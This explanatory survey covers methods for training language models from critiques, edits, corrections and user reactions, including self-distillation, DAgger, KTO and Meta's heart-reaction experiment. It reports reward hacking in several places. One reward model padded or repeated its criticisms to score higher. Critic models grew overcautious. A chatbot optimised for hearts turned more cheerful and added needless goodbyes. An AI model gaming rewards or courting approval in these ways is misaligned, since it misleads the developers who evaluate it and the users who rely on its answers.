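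Song and colleagues compared two training methods on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about working out who always lies and who always tells the truth. First-answer accuracy reached 37.3% after training on single answers with rewards alone, and 35.2% after training on two answers with a critique in between. But on a puzzle called Binary Matrix, switching from the first method to the second raised first-answer accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

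### Self-distillation and the choice of baseline

Their first remedy, RLTF-SD, uses self-distillation: it trains the policy to answer without the critique as it would answer with it. It takes the second answer, y₁, and changes its probability given the bare question:

update = (R(y₁) − b) × the gradient of log π(y₁ | x₀)

Moving the parameters along the gradient makes y₁ more probable. The number in front of the gradient sets the size of the step, and a negative number reverses its direction. RLTF-SD adds this update to the ordinary reinforcement learning updates for both answers.

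The baseline, b, is the reward that counts as average. Subtracting it makes training less noisy. The usual baseline comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Here, GRPO would compare the second answers with one another.

This choice fails when the critiques work well. If all the second answers are right, each has a reward of 1 and the average is also 1, so every update is zero. With N samples that each succeed with probability p, the chance that all the rewards are equal is

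pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

With 8 samples and a 95% success rate after the critique, the probability that the samples are all correct or all incorrect is 0.95⁸ plus a negligible amount, or about 66%. On about two-thirds of prompts, the policy would learn nothing from correct answers that it may still be unable to produce without the critique.

RLTF-SD instead sets b to the average reward of the first answers. If two of the eight first answers were right, b is 0.25, so each correct second answer has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. As the first answers improve, b rises towards 1 and the updates for correct answers shrink.

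Song and colleagues also considered subtracting the reward of the particular first answer that led to each second answer. This gives a weight of zero whenever both answers are right, even if the policy usually gets the question wrong, and it generally makes the updates noisier.

The policy wrote y₁ with the critique in view, so an exact correction would multiply each update by π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁), a product of one ratio per token. Over 200 tokens, this product is about 0.00004 if each ratio is 0.95 and about 17,000 if each is 1.05. A few answers would dominate training, so RLTF-SD leaves the correction out and accepts some bias. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, versions that kept the correction were less stable, even with limits on its size. Imitating only the correct second answers, much as ILF does, also gave worse results than RLTF-SD.

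### Learning to predict the critique

RLTF-FM, the other remedy, trains the policy to predict the critique. The policy receives a prompt containing the question, its own answer and a request for feedback. Training then raises the probability of the critique the critic wrote, alongside the usual reinforcement learning on rewards.

Learning to criticise improves answers partly because rewards are scarce at the start of training, while every failure comes with a critique. If an untrained model solves a fraction ε of problems, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the gradient. That is about 17 attempts for Knights and Knaves, where the model initially solved 5.8% of problems, and about 1,000 for Binary Matrix, where it solved 0.1%.

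A model uses the same parameters to write critiques and answers, so internal features that help it spot a mistake can also help it avoid one. Song and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model early in training, when its answers have hardly changed.

The policy can also critique its own answers when in use and use the critiques to revise them. RLTF-FM increased the gain from these revisions on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

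### What the critiques added

A language model, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters), rather than people, wrote all the critiques in these experiments. The model being trained was Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). The table gives the quality of its first answer, written without a critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are the fraction of answers that were correct, and writing scores are ratings by models on a scale from 1 to 10. Names in brackets are training datasets.

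| Test | Untrained | Rewards only, one answer | Rewards only, two answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
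| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In the two-answer column, "rewards only" means that the policy was updated using only rewards, though it still had the critique in its prompt for the second answer. Gains were large on two of the puzzles, where test problems closely resembled training problems, and smaller in mathematics. The largest gain over reward-only training on AIME24 amounts to about one of its 30 problems.

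To test whether the critiques' content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. RLTF-SD did worse with these verdicts on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so its gain doesn't come entirely from a second attempt and a verdict. In ordinary two-answer training, which has no self-distillation, even detailed critiques had little effect on first answers in Knights and Knaves, and replacing them with verdicts made little difference.

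The results do not show how well human critiques would work. A critic about 30 times the learner's size may pass on knowledge that the learner lacks, much as a demonstration would. Song and colleagues also note that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and may need filtering.

### Changing only the tokens at fault

RLTF-SD raises or lowers the probability of a whole second answer. Another form of self-distillation needs no second answer. The policy writes an answer, and software then calculates how probable each of its tokens would have been with the critique in the prompt:

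signal for a token = log P(token, with critique) − log P(token, without critique)

Suppose the model gave "Sun" a probability of 0.6, and would give it 0.05 after reading the critique about the Moon. The signal is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes "Sun" less probable at that point. A word with the same probability in both cases gets a signal of zero. Instead of a critique, the model can also read a reference solution, an error message or a user's reply.

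This only works if the model can already understand the extra text. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the version of the model that sees the critique has not been trained to use it.

The form of the text also affects what the model learns. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and varied only the text it was given. The model answered an average of 30.6% of test questions correctly after training with full reference solutions, and 35.8% after training with critiques that followed its own steps. Training with GRPO, which used only right-or-wrong rewards, reached 19.7%.

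The token signals suggest why. A reference solution uses different notation and phrasing from the model's answer, so it made almost every token of that answer look less probable, including those in correct steps. The step-by-step critique concentrated the negative signal around the mistake. This supports the explanation that ILF did poorly with reference programs because unfamiliar answers teach a model to change things that were already right.

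The wording of the critique also mattered, because the signal for a step still came out negative if the critique of it was only "This step is correct". The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model given the reference solution, had to copy the correct steps word for word and replace the faulty one, so its critiques were close to corrections. The five-point gap between the two kinds of text is weak evidence because the test had only 30 problems and Kara and Ersoy picked the best point in training separately for each method.

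### Textual feedback in Composer 2.5

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used this kind of self-distillation to train its commercial coding model, Composer 2.5. The model works as an agent, taking many steps in a row, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. One attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward, so the reward gives reinforcement learning little information for correcting it.

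Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty step, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint, the same model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and valid tools a higher one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that step only. The usual reward still applies to the whole task. Cursor used the method on several behaviours, including coding style and how the model communicates.

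Cursor describes constructing the hints itself, rather than taking them from users' critiques. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the method and describes experiments on a different, publicly available model. In the main test, the designers chose rules in advance, such as including a table in the final message, and wrote one fixed piece of feedback for each. A language model judged whether each message followed the rules, and a failure triggered the matching feedback, so people didn't respond to individual answers.

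The test covered seven style rules. On three of them, compliance stayed at 0% with GRPO because the model never followed the rule by chance and so never earned a reward for it. With Cursor's method, compliance on those three reached 55% to 85%. Averaged over all seven, compliance was 37% with GRPO, 51% with self-distillation alone and 80% with Cursor's combination of the two. The model solved 33% of coding tasks with either GRPO or the combination, the same as when it trained only on coding.

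Frans and colleagues found that feedback had to be restricted to failed steps. In another test, the model had to include a status report in verse at every step. It solved fewer coding tasks when the feedback appeared at every step than when it appeared only after a failure. Giving self-distillation too much weight made the model's choices more random and its answers longer, and then both its style and its coding collapsed. The experiments mostly tested style and format, so they don't show whether fixed hints would help a model solve harder problems.

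### Using critiques to train a reward model

Critiques can also improve the model that judges answers. The reward models described so far output a single number, while a generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning on preference comparisons, rewarding it when it picks the answer people preferred.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in their ICML conference paper, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, that this reward is too easy to earn because there are only two possible verdicts, so a model can be right for bad reasons. In one example, a reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the better-structured one. A person had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. When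 Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters.

Training a model to write sound critiques requires a way to recognise them, and asking another model directly whether a critique is sound is unreliable. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 86% when it compared the critique's main points with those in a human critique.

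A critic model can also be trained without human critiques, by rewarding its critiques based on the refinements they lead to. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when this was the only reward, critics rewarded for correct final answers became too cautious and left many mistakes in place. Adding extra reward for fixing wrong answers led critics to prompt changes that made right answers wrong. They got better results by first training the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones.

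Wang and colleagues chose the comparison with human critiques. Their reward for each judgement is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique is close enough to the human one, where λ is a bonus of at most 1

GPT-5 mini measures closeness with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's main points that the person also made) and recall (the share of the person's points that the model also made). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the bonus requires a score above 0.5. If a person made two points and the model makes three, including both of the person's, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the model makes 20 points, including those two, recall is still 1 but F1 is only 0.18.

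When the team used recall alone, the reward model learned to produce long lists of criticisms. Using F1 didn't stop reward hacking completely. In longer training runs, the model repeated the same criticism, so the team told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

The training data included human critiques for 36,255 of its 164,062 comparisons. These critiques came from the HelpSteer3 project, whose dataset of feedback and edits drew on more than 7,000 annotators (*HelpSteer3*, 2025). For the other comparisons, Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if compared with a human one. They kept updating MetaRM as the reward model's critiques changed, because its predictions otherwise became less accurate. In an earlier trial, they gave the bonus only where human critiques existed. This worked worse than using no critiques at all, which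 they attribute to inconsistent rewards.

The full method improved a 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven tests of agreement with known preferences or correct answers. The gain was modest: average accuracy was 63.4%, against 61.6% for the same training without the critique bonus. (Wang and colleagues print 64.8% for the first figure, but their seven scores average 63.4%.)

They then used each reward model to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Four language models compared the two policies' answers to a set of difficult prompts. On average, they rated the answers of the policy trained with the critique-based reward model as better 52% of the time, worse 39% of the time, and tied the rest of the time. Human critiques influenced this policy only through the reward model, and no person judged the final answers.

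## How are corrections and edits turned into training?

A correction already contains the better text, so developers don't need a model to work out what the person wanted. They still have to decide how to use it. When someone changes "Sun" to "Moon" in the 50-word explanation of tides, developers can treat the edited version as an answer to imitate, as the winner of a comparison with the original, or as evidence about a single word. (Some applications instead turn edits into written notes about a user's preferences, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.)

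### Three uses of one edit, and a fourth

Imitation uses supervised fine-tuning to raise the probability of all 50 words in the edited version. This gives the policy a complete answer to copy, but the policy had already written 49 of the words. If it gave each of those 49 words a probability of 0.5 and "Moon" a probability of 0.3, the unchanged words would contribute 34.0 to the loss and "Moon" only 1.2. The training example also leaves out the original answer, so "Sun" becomes less probable only because the probabilities at that position must sum to one.

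DPO can use the edited version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The five words before the edit cancel out because they are the same in both versions. That leaves the difference between "Moon" and "Sun", plus small differences in the probabilities of the 44 later words, which depend on what came before. The edited version can still be poor, as long as it is better than the original. But the pair doesn't record how much the person changed.

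Training can also raise the probability of "Moon" and lower that of "Sun" at that one point, ignoring every other word. This focuses training on the mistake, but it works less well for some edits. If someone deletes the last sentence, the edited version has no new word to make more likely. If someone moves a paragraph, software that compares the two versions may mark the whole paragraph as changed even though its wording is the same.

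A fourth use treats the amount of editing as a cost, calculated as the number of words added, removed or replaced, divided by the length of the answer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses this use alongside imitation and comparison. Developers train a model to predict the cost, then use reinforcement learning to make low-cost answers more probable. The cost reflects the size of an edit but not its content. In a 50-word answer, changing "Sun" to "Moon" has a cost of 0.02, while rewording a harmless ten-word sentence could have a cost of 0.2.

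### Extra weight on the changed words

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an early test of word-level corrections, gave the changed words extra weight and kept the rest. Its model described images and often mentioned things that weren't there. Annotators corrected the wrong segments in the model's answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each, and about two-fifths of the corrections concerned objects.

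Some researchers have preferred corrections to rankings because an edited answer keeps most of the original's length and phrasing, so the model is less likely to learn differences unrelated to accuracy.

Their method scores an answer by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens, giving changed tokens a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. It then uses this score in the DPO loss. In the tides example, if each word is treated as one token, "Moon" would get 5/54 of the weight, or 9%, compared with 2% if all words were weighted equally.

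On 146 test prompts, human annotators found unsupported statements in 74.7% of the original model's answers and 55.5% of the trained model's. Part of this improvement came from fine-tuning on a human-labelled set of questions about images, which lowered the rate to 65.1%. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5%, and the extra weight accounts for the last two points, or about three answers. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only mistakes about objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9% of answers.

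Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 human comparisons of image descriptions. It made unsupported statements about as often after training on these comparisons as it did after training on only 200 corrections. The comparisons came from a different project, so the two datasets differed in more than the kind of feedback.

### Edited answers in Llama 3

Corrections can also supplement comparisons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred the better one on a four-level scale. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen answer, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback and having it write a refinement. This produced a ranking of three answers (edited first, then chosen, then rejected), which contains three comparisons. The edited answer shows how the chosen one still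 fell short. Meta, Llama 3's developer, used these rankings to train its reward model.

Meta also found that DPO sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly when the chosen and rejected answers contained the same formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message. The team suspected that the loss was raising a token's probability in one answer while lowering it in the other. They left these tokens out of the loss and added a small imitation term to keep the chosen answer from becoming less probable. An edited answer shares almost all its words with the original, so pairs made from edits may be especially prone to this conflict in the shared words after the first change.

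### Models that learn to write corrections

Few users write corrections, but many complain. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, trained a model to turn complaints into corrected replies, much as ILF's refinement model turns critiques into better programs. Their method, Juicer, has four steps:

1. A classifier reads each chatbot reply, along with the user's next message, and predicts whether the user was satisfied.
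2. A corrector reads the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, then writes 60 possible replacements.
3. The classifier picks the replacement most likely to satisfy the user.
4. Developers fine-tune the chatbot on the replacements and on its good replies.

The corrector learned from 1,376 corrections written by crowdworkers, and from cases in which the chatbot gave a good reply after a complaint. Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", weren't usable because they didn't show what a good reply would be. Shi and colleagues judged a complaint usable if the chatbot's next reply was close to it in meaning, and kept about 62% of cases.

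The chatbot was BlenderBot 2, a 3-billion-parameter model that is now far out of date. Crowdworkers who talked to it rated 33.2% of its replies as good. This rose to 39.4% after fine-tuning on the human corrections alone, 41.9% with Juicer, and 45.5% when training also used the bad replies as examples to avoid. Juicer's average rating for whole conversations exceeded the original chatbot's only when training also used the bad replies.

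These results came from a dataset in which people explained every bad reply. On that dataset, the classifier was about 95% accurate when given the user's next message and about 75% accurate without it. On conversations with a deployed chatbot, whose users didn't have to explain anything, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad replies) was only 60%.

The *HelpSteer3* project later gathered edits on a larger scale. One group of annotators wrote critiques, and a separate group edited 14,461 answers to follow them. The project left out answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, which needed no editing, or not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. Some annotators ignored the critiques and changed what they disliked instead. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it, while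 good edits to the same answers lengthened them slightly.

The project fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to produce the edited answer from the original and the critiques. About 30% of the time, this model returned the original unchanged even when the critiques named clear faults, probably because human edits keep most of the original words and the model can predict nearly all of an edit by copying. In the tides example, an unchanged copy gets 49 of 50 words right.

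The project fixed this by returning to comparisons. It trained a reward model to prefer good edits to bad ones and to unchanged copies, then trained the editor with reinforcement learning. The editor then stopped returning unchanged copies. Critiques mattered mainly for difficult requests. Before reinforcement learning, an editor trained without critiques lowered the original model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 85.0 to 84.5, while one trained with critiques raised it to 86.4.

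The editing system can also produce training data for a model that answers without it. The project generated several drafts and edits for each prompt, kept the edited answer that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned models to give that answer directly. The model that had written the drafts improved from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard. The critic and the editor had learned from human examples, but models wrote the answers used for this fine-tuning.

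### When people fix only part of an answer

Someone who changes "Sun" to "Moon" may leave other faults in place. Misra and colleagues analyse how this affects learning from edits. They define γ as the lowest probability, over all possible answers, that one edit turns an answer into the best possible one. Under their assumptions, the edited answers are closer to ideal behaviour than the originals were:

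gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

The gap is the distance between the policy's answer probabilities and those of an ideal policy. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the gap can remain, and imitating more edits of the same kind won't remove the rest. Ten successive rounds, each with new edits of the latest policy's answers, would leave at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original gap.

Treating edits as comparisons avoids this limit if the relative rates at which users would change one answer into another and back match the ideal policy's relative probabilities for those answers. For example, if users would change the Sun version into the Moon version 50 times as often as the reverse, the ideal policy must make the Moon version 50 times as probable as the Sun version. Under this condition, the edits follow the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO can approach the ideal policy if the data cover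 enough of the relevant answers. Learning from how much users edit works better when that amount is simple to predict.

The experiments tested imitation and DPO with a language model playing the user. A thorough editor applied every preference in a hidden list, while a partial editor applied only some of them each time. In the final test, a thorough editor revised the trained policy's answers. The table shows the average amount of editing, so lower is better.

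| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from partial edits. DPO was less sensitive to the editor but not reliably better, and with thorough edits of summaries it did worse than no training. The DPO-trained policies tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the team cut off the repetitions before scoring. Combining the losses worked best for summaries but gave almost no improvement on emails with partial edits.

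### Corrections in the middle of a task

In a long task, an early mistake changes what the learner faces next. A coding agent that opens the wrong file will go on to read the wrong code, and recordings of an expert doing the job properly don't show how to recover. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced, collects corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

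1. An expert does the task, and developers train a policy to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches.
3. Developers add these actions to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far and return to step 2.

For each action, the expert decides whether they agree and, if not, what the learner should have done (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

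The benefit shows up in how mistakes accumulate. Take a task of T = 100 steps and a learner trained by plain imitation, which differs from the expert with probability ε = 0.001 in situations the expert reaches. After one mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar and get every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore cost 100 wrong steps, one at step 2 can cost 99, and so on. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

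0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05

The general limit is higher because ε is an average over the steps. If all the risk falls on step 1, the chance of a mistake there is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, and that mistake can make all 100 steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then 10, which is T²ε. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the limit to 40.

DAgger trains the learner on situations that it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. If its error rate there is also 0.001, it makes an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes. If the expert took over partway through the task, letting the learner take one more step first would reduce performance only if that step was wrong. If u is the largest such reduction, the total reduction over all T steps is at most uTε, which is 0.1 when u is 1. Doubling the length of the task only doubles this limit, to 0.2.

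This result has several conditions:

- The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a wrong action costs five steps, the limit is 0.5. If it ruins the whole task, u is 100 and the limit is back at 10.
- The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, which suggests around 100 rounds in this example when u is 1.
- Some policy must have a low error rate across all the situations collected. Those that follow mistakes may be harder than the ones an expert meets, so the rate may be above 0.001.
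- The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, a mathematical condition that large neural networks generally don't meet. It also covers the best policy from any round, which may not be the last one.

### A model as the expert

Asking a person for the right action at every step, round after round, is expensive, so recent work with language models uses a stronger model as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix problems in real software. Their expert, a 30-billion-parameter model, gave the right action at every step. They also had it carry out some of the steps itself, fewer as training went on, because a weak agent working alone often fails early, leaving the expert to label situations where the task is already lost.

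The agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software. The best alternative scored 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points lower. It also learned in situations the agent reached, but it adjusted the probabilities of the agent's own tokens towards the expert's. DAgger needs only the expert's actions, so developers can use an expert whose probabilities they can't see.

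A corrected action can also be the preferred action in a comparison. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), the agent proposes an action at each point in a recording of an expert, and training makes the expert's action more probable than a plausible but wrong proposal. On StableToolBench, a test of software tool use, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.1% after imitation and 90.9% with this method. The wrong actions are on-policy, but the situations come from the expert's recordings, so the agent doesn't practise recovering from its mistakes.

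### Critiques instead of corrected actions

Suppose an airline's customer service agent changes a booking without asking the customer to confirm. The corrected action is a message asking for confirmation. A critique can state whether the agent should confirm every change or only those that cost money, which the corrected action doesn't show.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested whether such explanations help beyond the correction itself. Four models acted as agents in simulated customer service for airlines and shops (τ²-Bench) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). Each made 16 attempts at every training task. Gemma 4 31B then reviewed each step and wrote a one-sentence critique and a corrected action for every mistake. It could see information hidden from the agents, such as reference actions or the product the customer wanted. No people gave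 feedback, and a model also played the customers in τ²-Bench.

The team used the same attempts and expert reviews to compare four kinds of training. The first replaced each mistake with the corrected action. The other three left the mistake in the conversation, followed by a fixed message saying it was wrong. Of these, one trained the agent to produce the corrected action, one the critique, and one the critique followed by the corrected action. In the final tests, the agents worked without critiques or warnings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

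| Setting and agent | Untrained | Critique and correction | Critique only | Correction after mistake | Mistake replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
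| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

Training on both critiques and corrections beat replacing the mistake in all eight cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The average drops to 5.6 without Nemotron on WebShop, which gained 27.3 points. Critiques alone beat corrections alone in every case, by an average of 5.0 points, although the agents never practised the corrected action for those mistakes. Leaving the mistake in view made little difference by itself in most cases.

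A corrected action probably gives too little information when several rules would lead to the same action and the agent has to apply the right one elsewhere. Changing "Sun" to "Moon" avoids this problem because the new word is the missing fact. This explanation fits the results, but Zeng and colleagues don't establish why critiques help. The agents trained on critiques also learned from different text, which wasn't matched in length to the corrections.

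The critic's knowledge mattered more than detailed instructions on what to look for. When the expert couldn't see the hidden information, success on τ²-Bench fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller agents. Without that information, the two smaller Gemma agents scored 34.2% and 44.7%, below the 35.9% and 49.7% they reached when an informed expert's corrections replaced their mistakes. With the hidden information, Gemma 4 31B could even improve by learning from critiques of its own attempts.

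Imitating the expert's successful attempts gave mixed results. On τ²-Bench, it slightly beat critiques and corrections for the two smaller Gemma agents. On WebShop, the three smaller agents completed only 15% to 19% of tasks, fewer than before training. They learned to keep searching as the expert did, but not when to stop and buy.

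## What can a model learn from users' reactions and replies?

Some chatbot users press a reaction button. Others complain, rephrase the request or say thanks in their next message, and many leave. Developers can record all of this without asking users for extra work. But a reaction or reply rarely comes with a better answer to imitate or a second answer to compare with the first.

### Training on unpaired thumbs

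Suppose one user gives a thumbs up to an explanation of tides and another gives a thumbs down to a soup recipe. DPO can't use these votes because it needs two answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

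Like DPO, KTO tracks how much training has changed an answer's probability:

r(A) = log(π(A)/π₀(A))

It then compares this change with a reference point, z:

loss for a good answer = w × (1 − sigmoid(β × (r(A) − z)))

loss for a bad answer = w × (1 − sigmoid(β × (z − r(A))))

The reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own answers, which equals the KL divergence from the starting policy. In DPO, the rejected answer serves as the reference point. Suppose β and w are both 1, z is 0.2, and training has doubled an answer's probability, so r is 0.69. The loss is 0.38 if the user gave the answer a thumbs up and 0.62 if they gave it a thumbs down. If training makes a good answer more probable only by changing the policy's style in all its answers, z rises too and the loss hardly falls.

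Calculating z exactly would require generating many new answers during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and average r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero.

The weight w can differ between good and bad answers, which helps when one kind of vote is much rarer. The KTO paper recommends giving good answers 10 to 15 times as much weight as bad ones when there is one good answer for every ten bad. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model when 90% of the good examples were removed and the weights were adjusted.

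KTO also gives little weight to labels that conflict strongly with what the policy has learned. With β at 1, if r is 6 below z for an answer labelled good, the adjustment is only about a hundredth of what it would be if r equalled z. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but the policy may fail to learn unusual answers that users wanted.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral 7B on a public set of conversations, with only one labelled answer per prompt. GPT-4 rated the model's answers better than reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on full pairs. The margin of error was about four points, so KTO appears to have matched DPO with 72% less data. However, the labels came from preference comparisons, with each winner counted as good and each loser as bad, whereas votes in a real product come only from users who choose to give them.

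### Hearts in a live chatbot

Meta tested heart reactions in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold a finger on an answer to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users came back. If the share of answers with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

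The team trained a reward model on a million answers to predict the probability of a heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of those answers would have had one, so the team included more answers with hearts, bringing them to 10% of the total. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it and said nothing. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

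The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on three rewards: the predicted chance of a heart, and scores for helpfulness and safety from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. They varied only the weight on hearts and tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
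|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the rate from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

Training on users' heart reactions mainly changed the policy's tone. Its answers became more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Users often add a heart as they finish a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the most heavily optimised version sometimes added a goodbye for no reason.

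### Chats that researchers can study

A reply can convey much more than a heart reaction. Companies rarely publish their users' chats, so much of the research on replies relies on WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations anonymously.

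A later release runs to July 2025 but has huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, describes this activity as non-conversational and excludes most of it by using only conversations from before September 2024.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat to build a dataset of 20,281 preference pairs. GPT-4 checked users' messages for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. The new answer became the preferred one, and the answer the user had complained about became the rejected one. Users' complaints determined what the pairs were about, but no user chose between the two answers.

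### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

Another method uses the user's reply to train the model without generating a new answer. For example, a user asks a model whether water is wet and tells it to answer YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies self-distillation to exchanges like this one. Each word of the original answer gets the same kind of signal as with critiques, but the user's next message replaces the critique as the extra text.

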